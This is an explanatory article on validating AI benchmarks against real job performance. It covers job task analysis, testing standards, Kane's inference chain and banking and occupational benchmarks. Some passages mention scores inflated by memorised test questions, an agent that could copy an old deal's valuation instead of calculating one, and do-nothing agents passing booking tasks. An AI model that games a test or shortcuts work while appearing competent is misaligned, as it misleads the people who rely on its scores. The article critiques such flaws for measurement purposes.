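# Linking AI benchmark tasks to real job performance: job task analysis and validity standards

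## Why a benchmark score does not by itself show job competence

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a system on the tasks and publish the score, usually a percentage, which other people use to compare systems or follow progress from year to year. Most benchmarks cover something narrow, such as competition mathematics or fixing faulty code, but some designers want their scores to show how well a system would do a particular job. People who write licensing and hiring tests have worked on the same problem for human candidates for decades, and AI researchers have begun to borrow two of their tools. Job task analysis is a systematic study of what people in a job do. Validity standards set out the evidence a test needs before anyone treats its score as a measure of competence.

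Researchers first tried to connect language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) with jobs by giving the models the exams that people take, without using job task analysis or validity standards.

### Professional exams as benchmarks

OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and advertised "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". According to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, perhaps the most widely publicised result was its score on the Uniform Bar Exam. Most US jurisdictions require people to pass a bar exam before they may practise law, and *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2024), which documented the result, found that the model would pass in every jurisdiction that uses the uniform version. An Illinois Tech news item with the same title gave the score as 75 percent, against an average of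 68, which placed GPT-4 in the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had reached the 10th.

Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, began by imagining what an employer would do if ChatGPT's résumé arrived in a job interview. They assembled 1,149 multiple-choice tests for professional certifications, set the pass mark at 70 percent, and found that the older GPT-3 passed 39 percent of them without preparation. GPT-3.5 passed the test for wine sommeliers. A person who passes such a test has very probably tasted a good deal of wine, but Noever and Ciolino acknowledge that the model relied on acquired knowledge and had no direct experience. They still present the benchmark as a measure of employable skills.

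Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, objected to this whole way of testing in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They wrote that it is "not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". Their two arguments are not equally strong against the bar exam result.

The first problem is contamination, which means that the model's training data already contained the test questions or close copies of them. Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It regularly solved problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12, and its training data ended that month. Given only a problem's title, it could produce a link to the contest it came from. This is good evidence of memorisation in programming, but weaker evidence for the bar exam, where OpenAI seems to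 have used newly written questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote. Even with new questions, practice on old ones could raise the score without making the model much more useful in a law office, because bar questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work.

Their second argument is that professional exams favour subject knowledge, which language models are best at, over practical skill, which is harder to test in a standard form. The bar exam is a partial exception because essays make up 30 percent of the mark, and a performance test, in which candidates write a legal document from a file of materials, makes up another 20 percent. Accounts differ on how well GPT-4 did on these written parts. Illinois Tech described its answers as generally on par with the model answers that state bars publish. Martínez, who re-evaluated the result, said in the New York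 State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that GPT-4 struggled particularly with essays when compared with practising lawyers, and that essays are closer to what a lawyer does every day. If he is right, the overall mark hid a weakness in the part of the exam most like the job.

### Why the same pass means less for a model

A bar exam score can be informative about a person because the examiners already know a lot about the people who take the exam. Candidates have usually been through law school, can remember last week's meeting, and will ask a colleague when something looks odd. People who know the law also tend to be able to use it, since they learn both through the same years of study. The exam tests only part of a candidate's competence, and examiners infer the rest from experience with other human candidates. They have no such experience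 with language models. A model might have more legal knowledge than nearly every candidate and still fail to detect that a client has left out the important fact.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the point in statistical terms. Test makers commonly assume that a score on question $i$ depends on an underlying trait:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the trait (knowledge of contract law, say), $\alpha_i$ is the question's baseline, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer tracks the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Test makers estimate $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_i$ from the answers of a defined group of people. To carry the interpretation over to another group $g$, they need a property called measurement invariance:

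$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Test takers with the same amount of the trait being measured must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A model that gets questions right by recalling near copies would violate this condition, because it would score higher than a person with the same understanding of the subject. Sühr and colleagues compare the situation to a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

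They mainly target tests of intelligence and personality, which a model may not have in any human sense. Job competence is an easier case in one respect. A tax return is correct or incorrect regardless of who prepared it, and an employer who wants correct tax returns does not need to settle whether the system that prepares them understands tax as an accountant does. Testing the work itself therefore avoids much of the problem. But anyone who reads the score as a measure of the whole job is still inferring how the model would do work that the test left out, and patterns among human candidates are no guide to that.

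### From exam questions to work tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor asked for something like this in 2023, along with studies of professionals using AI in their own jobs. Later work supports the complaint that ordinary benchmarks differ greatly from ordinary work. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used a survey of Danish workers and a record of over four million prompts to the AI model Claude to sort everyday use into six capabilities, including summarising, reviewing work and structuring data. The benchmarks that developers usually report concentrate on code and factual recall, and Miller and Tang found a well-matched benchmark for only four of the six. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, ran 35 model configurations on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases, and found that rankings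 on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly. This finding is suggestive at most, because the tasks came from only 19 templates and Roig works for a company whose products give it an interest in the result.

Testing an AI system on work tasks requires a more complex setup than testing it on questions with fixed answers. The system is usually an AI agent, a language model run inside a program (the harness) that lets it open files, execute code and query databases over many steps. The agent produces a deliverable, such as the spreadsheet, slide deck or memo a manager would expect. Two good deliverables for the same request can look quite different, so graders use a rubric instead of an answer key. A rubric is a list of pass-or-fail checks written for that task, often with more weight on the important ones. For example, one check might require that the revenue figure on a slide match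 the figure in the accompanying spreadsheet.

Several benchmarks now use realistic job tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents covers investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. They are a clear improvement on exam questions, but realistic tasks can still be unrepresentative of the job. In 2026 Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, listed a best score of 77.1 percent on its investment banking tasks in *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) reports that those tasks take a human 1.36 hours on average and that only 17 percent of them require the agent to produce a file, whereas junior bankers spend much of their time producing files. Lau and colleagues built a competing benchmark, so they had reason to look for faults in this one. But even if the 77.1 percent is accurate for those tasks, it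 does not show that an agent can do three quarters of a junior banker's job, because it does not measure how much of the job the tasks cover.

### Job task analysis and the blueprint

If nobody chooses which tasks belong in a benchmark and in what proportion, the mix depends on which questions are available. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions, contains 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A simple average over all questions therefore gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry for no particular reason.

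Occupational testers decide in advance what share of a test each kind of task will get. They start with a job task analysis (also called a practice analysis), which is usually a survey in which people who hold the job rate how often they do each task, how long it takes and how consequential it is. The testers use these ratings to set the shares in a plan called a blueprint.

Here is an invented example. Suppose payroll clerks have three tasks: calculating pay from complete timesheets, chasing up missing or contradictory timesheets, and settling disputes with employees. A survey finds that these take 20, 50 and 30 percent of their hours. A benchmark designer in a hurry writes 100 calculation problems, because each has one right answer and a script can grade them all in a second. Two AI systems, A and B, would succeed at the three tasks at these rates:

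| Task | Share of hours | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating pay | 20% | 95% | 80% |
| Chasing up timesheets | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Settling disputes | 30% | 30% | 60% |

On the hurried benchmark A wins by 95 to 80. On a benchmark that follows the survey, A scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 48, while B scores 69. The calculation problems were realistic, the grading was flawless, and an employer who trusted the result would have bought the wrong system. (With human applicants the employer might have got away with it, since a clerk who calculates superbly and fails at most of everything else is a rare person.)

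Hours are only one possible basis for the shares. If a mishandled dispute can end in a lawsuit, there is a case for giving disputes more than 30 percent, which would change the scores again. A blueprint also doesn't improve the quality of the individual tasks. Handling a dispute described in a tidy paragraph with all the facts is different from handling one with an angry employee on the phone.

### BankerToolBench

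BankerToolBench, which Lau and colleagues published in April 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to apply the whole procedure to an AI benchmark. Most of them work at Handshake AI, an arm of the career platform Handshake that places academics and professionals inside AI labs to help train and evaluate models, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The benchmark consists of 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, who build the spreadsheets and slide decks behind mergers, share issues and corporate borrowing. In each task, an agent receives a request like one a senior banker would send, has access to company filings and market data, and must return finished files. Human bankers needed 5 hours per task on average and up to 21. The paper lists 502 bankers as contributors: 193 answered the job task analysis survey, 129 answered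 a separate survey on the value of AI in their work, 8 gave hour-long interviews, and 172 built and checked the tasks. The Decoder's headline is misleading because 330 of the 502 only answered questions about their work and tools. Bankers rated no output from the nine models tested as ready to send, but this finding covers only models available by early 2026.

### The order of the steps

A designer who wants a score to support a claim about a job has seven steps to complete, and a sceptical reader can ask for evidence at each one. The order matters because later steps cannot fix errors in earlier ones. For example, better grading would not have fixed the payroll benchmark.

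1. State the claim: which job, at what level of seniority, under what conditions. Validity standards apply from here on, and the basic question, in the definition that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use, is whether a test measures what it intends to measure.
2. Draw the boundary of the job and list its tasks, including those that no AI system could attempt at present.
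3. Survey people who do the job. A reader will want to know who answered, and whether they could add tasks missing from the list.
4. Turn the ratings into a blueprint, then compare the finished benchmark with it, since the tasks that designers manage to write are often not quite the ones they planned.
5. Write the tasks and rubrics so that they keep whatever makes the real work difficult, and check that the graders agree with competent professionals.
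6. Work out how far a score on the sampled tasks carries over to other tasks of the same kinds. With 100 tasks spread over a whole profession, some kinds will have only one or two examples.
7. Compare the scores with a separate measure of performance in the actual job.

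## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

Suppose a company publishes a benchmark score with the claim "this agent can do a junior banker's analytical work". Most of the terms in that claim are ambiguous. "This agent" may mean a language model, or that model in a specific harness with a specific set of tools. "Can do" may mean that the agent sometimes produces good work, or that it does so often enough for a bank to stop checking. "Analytical work" may or may not include finding out what the client wants. These interpretations need different evidence, so a benchmark designer has to choose one before writing any tasks.

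### What the testing standards require

Most US test developers follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The opening chapter of the current edition (2014), *Validity*, defines validity as how well theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular purpose, so a test has no validity of its own. The same mathematics score might be good evidence that a student has learned algebra but poor evidence that the student will do well at university, and anyone who interprets it both ways has to support each interpretation separately.

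A developer therefore starts by stating how scores will be interpreted and used, then breaks that claim into smaller propositions, each of which could be false. The chapter gives the example of a mathematics test that decides who may enter an advanced course. The school assumes that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers them, that a different set of questions would have given similar scores, that writing ability has little effect on the result, that success in the course can be measured, and that high scorers succeed more often. Strong evidence for one of these assumptions doesn't support the others. If a user, such as a bank, applies a benchmark to a purpose its developers never supported, the user has to find the evidence.

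The Standards group the evidence under five headings:

| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | Example for a banking benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | How well the tasks represent the work | Bankers compare the tasks with a survey of the job |
| Response processes | How test takers reach their answers, and how graders reach their marks | Researchers read the agent's logs to see whether it calculated a valuation or copied one from a website |
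| Internal structure | How results on different parts of the test relate to each other | Researchers check whether agents that do well on merger models also do well on debt models |
| Relations to other variables | How scores compare with other measures | A bank rates the same agents on live work |
| Consequences | What happens when people use the scores | A bank that reduces its checking counts the errors that reach clients |

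Few claims need all five kinds of evidence. According to *Validity*, how a test taker solves a problem may not matter if the construct (the thing a score is meant to measure) is only whether they solve it. The method does matter when a banking benchmark is used to support a claim about real deals. An agent could get a benchmark valuation right by finding the finished valuation of an old deal online, but it would have nothing to copy for a new, confidential deal. Anyone making such a claim should therefore read the logs to see how the agent got its answers.

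### Job analysis in hiring and licensing tests

For tests about jobs, content evidence usually starts with a job task analysis. The Standards describe how to build a job sample test from one. Developers list the tasks by observing the job and consulting experts, who rate how important, critical or frequent each task is. The developers then draw a random or stratified sample from the highly rated tasks, and candidates do these tasks under standard conditions away from the job.

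The chapter on workplace testing and credentialing adds that developers who rely mainly on test content as evidence of validity must show a close link between that content and the requirements of the job. For credentialing tests, which decide who gets a licence or certificate, a job or practice analysis normally defines what the test covers. The *Credentialing checklist* treats job analysis as best practice in licensing and certification.

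The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) covers hiring and promotion in more detail in its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). SIOP expects an analysis of the work when an employer builds a test from job content or has to decide which aspects of performance a test should predict. It prescribes no single method and accepts a less detailed analysis where earlier research already shows what the job requires.

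A licensing board uses a test to decide whether a candidate is competent enough not to harm the public, while an employer uses one to predict which applicant will do better. The sentence about the junior banker resembles a licensing claim, but benchmark developers mostly publish rankings, which compare systems the way an employer compares applicants, so the top-ranked system can still be unfit for the job.

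The Standards are being revised. The three associations named the revision committee in June 2024 (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), and NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the foundations chapters for April 10, 2026. A later session by AERA and NCME was advertised as covering major changes to the applications chapters, which include workplace testing and credentialing. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues found that respondents wanted the new edition to address machine learning and automation. For now, designers should cite the 2014 edition.

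US law on job analysis is less settled. In 1978, federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how employers can justify a hiring test that screens out one group more than another. The guidelines' *Technical standards for validity studies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000) require a job analysis, except in some studies that compare test scores with job performance.

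In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines violate the Constitution because they pressure employers into racial discrimination. The department also concluded that the guidelines' validation requirements "radically deviate" from those in civil rights law, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules but kept the requirement that hiring practices be based on sound job analysis.

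The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, plans to rescind the guidelines. *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) lists this among ten intended actions, and *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not seem to have completed the rescission by early December 2026, but the guidelines have little support from the government that issued them. They never applied to AI benchmarks, and the dispute is about discrimination law, so it gives benchmark designers no reason to doubt job analysis as a method.

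### Messick's two threats

Psychologists used to treat content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, so a developer could choose whichever was easiest to establish. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued against this. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) summarises his view that validity is one judgement about what scores mean and how people use them, based on all five kinds of evidence, including consequences. The 2014 Standards follow Messick and refer to types of evidence instead of types of validity.

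Messick also named two ways a test can go wrong, and the Standards adopt both. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. A banking benchmark would have this fault if every task came with complete and consistent data, since junior bankers spend time reconciling figures that don't match. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something the test isn't meant to measure affects the scores. An agent might lose marks because the grader's software couldn't open its spreadsheet, or gain them because the grader favors long slide decks.

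A designer who reduces underrepresentation can increase irrelevant variance, and vice versa. Suppose the designer adds a clumsy financial data terminal to the test because real bankers use one. An agent that analyses companies well but can't navigate the terminal's menus will now score badly. Whether the terminal belongs in the test depends on the claim. If the claim is about analysis, the terminal adds irrelevant variance, but if it is about working at a bank that has this terminal, leaving it out would be underrepresentation.

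### Kane's chain, applied to the junior banker

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned these ideas into a procedure. He treats a claim about a score as a series of inferences, each with its own assumptions, and more ambitious claims need more support. There are usually four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

**Scoring** converts the files the agent returns into a number. It assumes that the graders reward what a competent banker would reward. The evidence for this is agreement between the graders and experienced bankers who mark the same files independently. It also helps to submit deliberately worthless work and see what it scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a set of airline booking tasks.

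**Generalization** is the step from the score on, say, 100 tasks to expected performance on all tasks of the same kinds under the same conditions. It needs an inspectable sampling plan, several tasks of each important kind, repeated runs (agents often give different results on the same task), and a margin of error.

**Extrapolation** is the inference from performance under test conditions to performance on the actual job. A designer can support it partly by comparing the test with the job analysis and listing what is missing, and more directly by measuring performance at work separately. Small differences in conditions may matter a good deal. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to simulate the customer. Caban reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared such simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The agents'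 success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations also underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

**Decision** leads from performance in the job to an action, such as letting the agent draft all the merger models. In an invented example, a banker needs 5 hours to build a model. The agent's drafts are acceptable 80 percent of the time. A reviewer needs 1 hour to check each draft and catches 90 percent of the faulty ones, which each take 6 hours to repair. The expected time per model is 1 + 0.18 × 6 = 2.08 hours, a saving of 2.92 hours. But 2 percent of the models now go out with an unnoticed fault. If bankers working alone made no such faults, the bank would lose overall once the average unnoticed fault did more damage than 146 hours of work are worth (2.92 ÷ 0.02).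 The benchmark supplies only the 80 percent, so the bank has to find out how good its reviewers are and how much damage an unnoticed fault does.

The claim is only as good as its weakest inference, so excellent grading cannot compensate for a missing extrapolation study. Reynolds adds that even when each inference is sound, they may fail to connect:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

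Two inferences can each have sufficient evidence for their declared uses even when the longer inference that combines them does not. Suppose a developer shows that a model does well on benchmark tasks, and a bank separately shows that a product built on this model, with human review, works on the bank's own deals. Both studies may be right, but the bank's result would stand even if the benchmark did not exist, so it replaces the benchmark as evidence rather than extending it. It is easy to combine the two results by mistake because both studies are about "banking work" done by "the model", although one tested a bare model and the other tested a product plus its reviewers.

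Reynolds gives an example from law. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because the tools looked up their sources. A later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries. The tools did look up sources, but the vendors had no evidence that this made the answers accurate.

### Is content evidence enough?

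If the tasks match an excellent survey, the grading is reliable and there are plenty of tasks, the designer can claim that the agent does this kind of task well under these conditions. That the agent would succeed in the job is a further claim. *Validity* states that a developer who argues that a test samples a domain, and therefore predicts performance in a related one, needs evidence for both the sampling and the prediction. Jobs also contain things that do not appear on a list of tasks. For example, a junior banker has to remember on Thursday what the client said on Monday, and an error in the first spreadsheet carries through to the documents that follow.

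Defenders of content evidence have a good reply, at least for work samples, which are tests made up of pieces of the job. A personality test is only a sign of how someone will work, so an employer needs evidence that it predicts job performance. Someone who welds the required joints in a welding test has already done the work, so it would be strange to require a correlation between test scores and job performance before believing that this person can weld. The Standards accept content as the principal evidence when a test samples job tasks with considerable fidelity, and the Uniform Guidelines let employers choose a content study over a criterion study.

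Mehrens, in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests*, argues that content evidence is the most appropriate kind for licences, because the inference is about the minimum competence needed to protect clients from harm. Content evidence also has a practical advantage. The usual criterion is a supervisor's rating, which can reflect favouritism, so a carefully graded work sample may be the better measure.

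This reply works to the extent that the test resembles the job. Under the Uniform Guidelines, too, an employer needs more evidence of other kinds the less the test's content, setting and product resemble the work. In BankerToolBench, the requests and the finished files resemble those in the job. The setting is less similar, since the agent does not work on the same deal for three weeks while the client changes its requests. Mehrens was also writing about teachers, whose licensing boards, like bar examiners, can rely on the candidates' training for what the exam leaves out.

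### How AI benchmarks compare with these standards

*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, is the largest check so far of whether AI benchmarks come with this sort of evidence. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Then 29 experts read the papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. They recorded the phenomenon each benchmark was meant to measure, its task, its scoring method and the claims its designers made.

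About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Under 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When choosing test items, 12 percent of the designers relied entirely on easily available data, and another 27 percent relied on it partly. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 31 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

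These figures are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also ends before the recent wave of job benchmarks, so real tasks are probably more common now. It covers only what designers wrote down, and a benchmark can measure its target well even if nobody wrote a justification. The review therefore doesn't support the conclusion Branford and Kraft (2026) draw from it in *The Benchmark Trap*, that many benchmarks are "largely useless". However, about half of the reviewed papers gave readers no reason to believe the designers' interpretation, and the Standards make developers responsible for providing one.

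Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, sample representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors and justify the validity of the result. Each recommendation comes with a checklist. For example, designers who need answers in a strict format should test separately whether models can produce that format, so that formatting mistakes aren't counted as lack of skill.

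Their example of poor sampling is the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so success on it doesn't predict success with larger numbers, which are hard for language models. A banking benchmark built from training course exercises might have the same defect, since the accounts in those exercises tend to be tidy.

Wallach and colleagues (2025), as described by Branford and Kraft, separate the background concept, which is everything people mean by a term, from the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition for one purpose. Designers can validate a test only against the systematised concept. "Junior banker's analytical work" is a background concept until someone specifies the products, level of seniority and kinds of output it includes.

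Reynolds also discusses Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who map evaluations to the specific claims they could support, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), who set out conditions under which a benchmark can support scientific inferences. Freiesleben has since objected that chains like Kane's do not explain what a capability such as reasoning is. This problem is serious for a reasoning benchmark but less so for a job benchmark, whose designers can define competence by the work itself.

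Caban tries to put numbers on the whole process, with the formula

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

where the three factors stand for the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users and of the grading. If these stages keep 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, at most 42 percent survives. The formula is a useful reminder that errors accumulate, and Caban presents it as a heuristic and not a theorem. 

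The 42 percent figure deserves little weight, because nobody has defined a unit of "valid signal" and Caban could not quantify the grading factor for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. The accompanying survey is more concrete. Of its 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers by hand to cover known problems, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

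### Do standards written for people apply to models?

Psychologists developed these standards by testing people, and some of the underlying assumptions may not hold for models. In people, abilities such as knowing the law and applying it tend to rise together, but a model may be strong in one and weak in the other. Developers can also train a model on the test or on close imitations of it, far more thoroughly than any candidate could study. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, add that models are sensitive to the wording of prompts, which weakens the usual assumption that a test measures a stable trait.

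Testing only a few models also makes criterion evidence imprecise. Testers usually summarise this evidence in a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and job performance across many people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. With the same correlation and nine models, the number that Lau and colleagues tested on BankerToolBench, it runs from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the test could be useless or could predict job performance very well. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes independent cases, and models from the same developer share training data and methods.

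However, little in the definition of validity depends on the test taker being human. Anyone who reads a score as competence is making an inference, and Kane's questions about that inference apply to an AI agent as well as to a welder. The differences between AI and human test takers mostly mean that designers need more evidence. If abilities don't rise together, a benchmark has to cover more of the job directly, because good results on one kind of task are weaker evidence of ability on the others. If prompts affect scores, the claim has to specify the prompt, harness and model version.

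Models are also easier to test than people in some ways. An agent can repeat a task fifty times without getting tired or, if the testers reset it, remembering its last attempt. A bank that wants to evaluate one agent can also test it directly, without needing a correlation across many agents. It can give the agent 200 representative past assignments that were never public, more than any employer could ask of a job applicant, and have bankers judge the results blind. If 160 are acceptable, the success rate is 80 percent, give or take about 6 points.

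There is a strong case for keeping the framework, but its usual numerical methods (norms from human candidates, coefficients from a handful of models) need to be replaced or at least given much wider margins of error. The bank's result would also go out of date sooner than a result about people, because applicants change little from year to year, while a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight. Any faults in the new version will be present in every copy.

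## Choosing the job and listing its tasks

Before listing any tasks, a designer has to choose the occupation, the level of seniority and the part of the job to cover. The occupation alone isn't specific enough. Nestoriak and Oh (2026), in *Work from Home*, studied US data on the tasks in individual jobs and found meaningful variation within a single occupation.

Seniority probably accounts for some of this. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), an analysis of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, found that core bookkeeping made up 68 percent of the task mentions for accountants in the lowest wage band but 49 percent in the highest, where compliance and data analysis took a larger share. The tasks employers advertise may differ from how people spend their hours, and pay is only a rough guide to seniority. Still, a benchmark that was two-thirds bookkeeping would support claims about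 junior accountants much better than claims about their managers.

The task list also needs a date. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that workers use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these tasks become a recurring part of their work. If that continues, jobs could gain tasks without changing titles.

BankerToolBench covers only the part of a junior banker's job that ends in a finished file. It excludes phone calls to clients, however often junior bankers make them, so any claim about job performance based on the benchmark must exclude them too.

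### Four rules for choosing the work

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, and ended up with 44 occupations. Total wages depend on headcount as well as pay, so a large occupation with modest salaries can rank above a small one with high salaries.

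To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They had the language model GPT-4o label each task in an occupation as digital or not, and weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t d_t}{\sum_t w_t} \geq 0.6$$

where $d_t$ is 1 for a digital task and 0 for any other, and $w_t$ is the task's weight. Suppose an occupation has three digital tasks with a weight of 2 each and one physical task with a weight of 6. Three quarters of its tasks are digital, but the weighted share is only 6/12, or 50 percent, so the occupation fails.

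The labels are a weak point. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) describes a similar filter, also run with GPT-4o, that occasionally excluded occupations such as nursing and teaching, which other researchers regard as exposed to AI. Patwardhan and colleagues compared their labels with an established economic classification of tasks, and the correlations were in the expected direction. This makes a gross error unlikely but does not rule out mistakes about particular occupations.

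Any rule of this kind excludes most manual work. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) counted 169 O\*NET tasks in seven construction occupations, 137 of which involve physical movement. Even in an occupation that qualifies, up to 40 percent of the weighted tasks can be non-digital. GDPval leaves out manual and physical tasks, along with tasks that require proprietary software, access to personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. A high score is therefore evidence about self-contained computer work in economically important occupations.

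In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that selecting work by its economic value amounts to asking which workers AI could replace. They wanted to know whether agents can do the work that people would like to hand over, and they used a database called WORKBank to identify that work. To build the database, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 workers how much they would like an AI system to do each of their tasks completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, workers considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they worried about their jobs. The average answer was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks.

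Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages and took 35, so the economic criterion they criticise still helps decide which occupations are included. Within these occupations, they kept duties that also scored above 3 and that an agent could do digitally, with a result someone could evaluate. The benchmark has 130 tasks. Reporters, for instance, most wanted to hand over checking facts against reference materials, so one task requires an agent to reconcile several years of water-quality data before assembling a package of articles. Li and colleagues compare this with a GDPval task, which is to edit a story from a ready-made packet of sources.

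A high score on JobBench would mean an agent can relieve people of work they don't want. It would be weak evidence that the agent can do the whole job, because the task selection excluded the duties people prefer to keep.

The selection has further problems. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 ratings, at most about eight per task on average, so a task that averages 3.1 is hard to distinguish from one that averages 2.9, even though they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. They also considered only tasks that people do at least monthly, which would exclude preparing the annual accounts, for example. Li and colleagues then ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents between them passed more than 90 percent of its rubrics. This is a sensible way to catch faulty rubrics, but it also discards tasks that no current agent can do.

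*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, covers 11 domains where very capable models bring the highest returns, including chip design, quantitative trading, law and the use of AI to improve AI. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose these domains because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from such sectors. They reject selection by share of GDP or by O\*NET occupation, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

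This may be a good way to follow progress at the frontier, but the domains are well chosen only if the revenue forecast is accurate. Kan and colleagues also looked for tasks that the best models seldom solve. The top score at launch in November 2026 was 12 percent, and nearly every model scored 0 in finance and law. An agent could score 0 and still do most of an ordinary analyst's work well, because the designers tried to avoid ordinary work.

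BankerToolBench covers only one profession at one level of seniority. Its clearest advantage over the broader benchmarks is that it has more tasks per occupation.

| Benchmark | How the designers chose the work | Tasks per occupation | What a high score would be evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Highest total wages among mostly digital occupations in large sectors | 30, of which 5 are public | Good self-contained computer work in large occupations |
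| JobBench | Duties that workers want to hand over, in occupations with high total wages | About 4 | Ability to take over unwanted work |
| GDPx | Domains where the designers expect the most AI revenue | Not organised by occupation | Progress on very hard problems in 11 domains |
| BankerToolBench | One profession at junior level | 100 | Competence at junior bankers' file-based work |

Four or five tasks can't represent an occupation, so the first two benchmarks support claims about their occupations as a group much better than claims about any single one. An employer who wants to know about accountants can't rely on the average and would learn little from the accounting tasks alone. BankerToolBench has the opposite limitation, since its results don't apply to accountants, or even to senior bankers, without further evidence.

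### Where task lists come from

Most designers start with O\*NET because it is free and covers nearly all occupations. It divides the US workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks, about 20 per occupation. Each task is either core or supplementary, and workers have rated most tasks for importance on a five-point scale and for frequency, from yearly or less to hourly. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), 17,951 of the tasks have a valid importance rating. The frequency ratings don't show how long a task takes, so in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had to assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long in order to interpret the ratings as shares of time.

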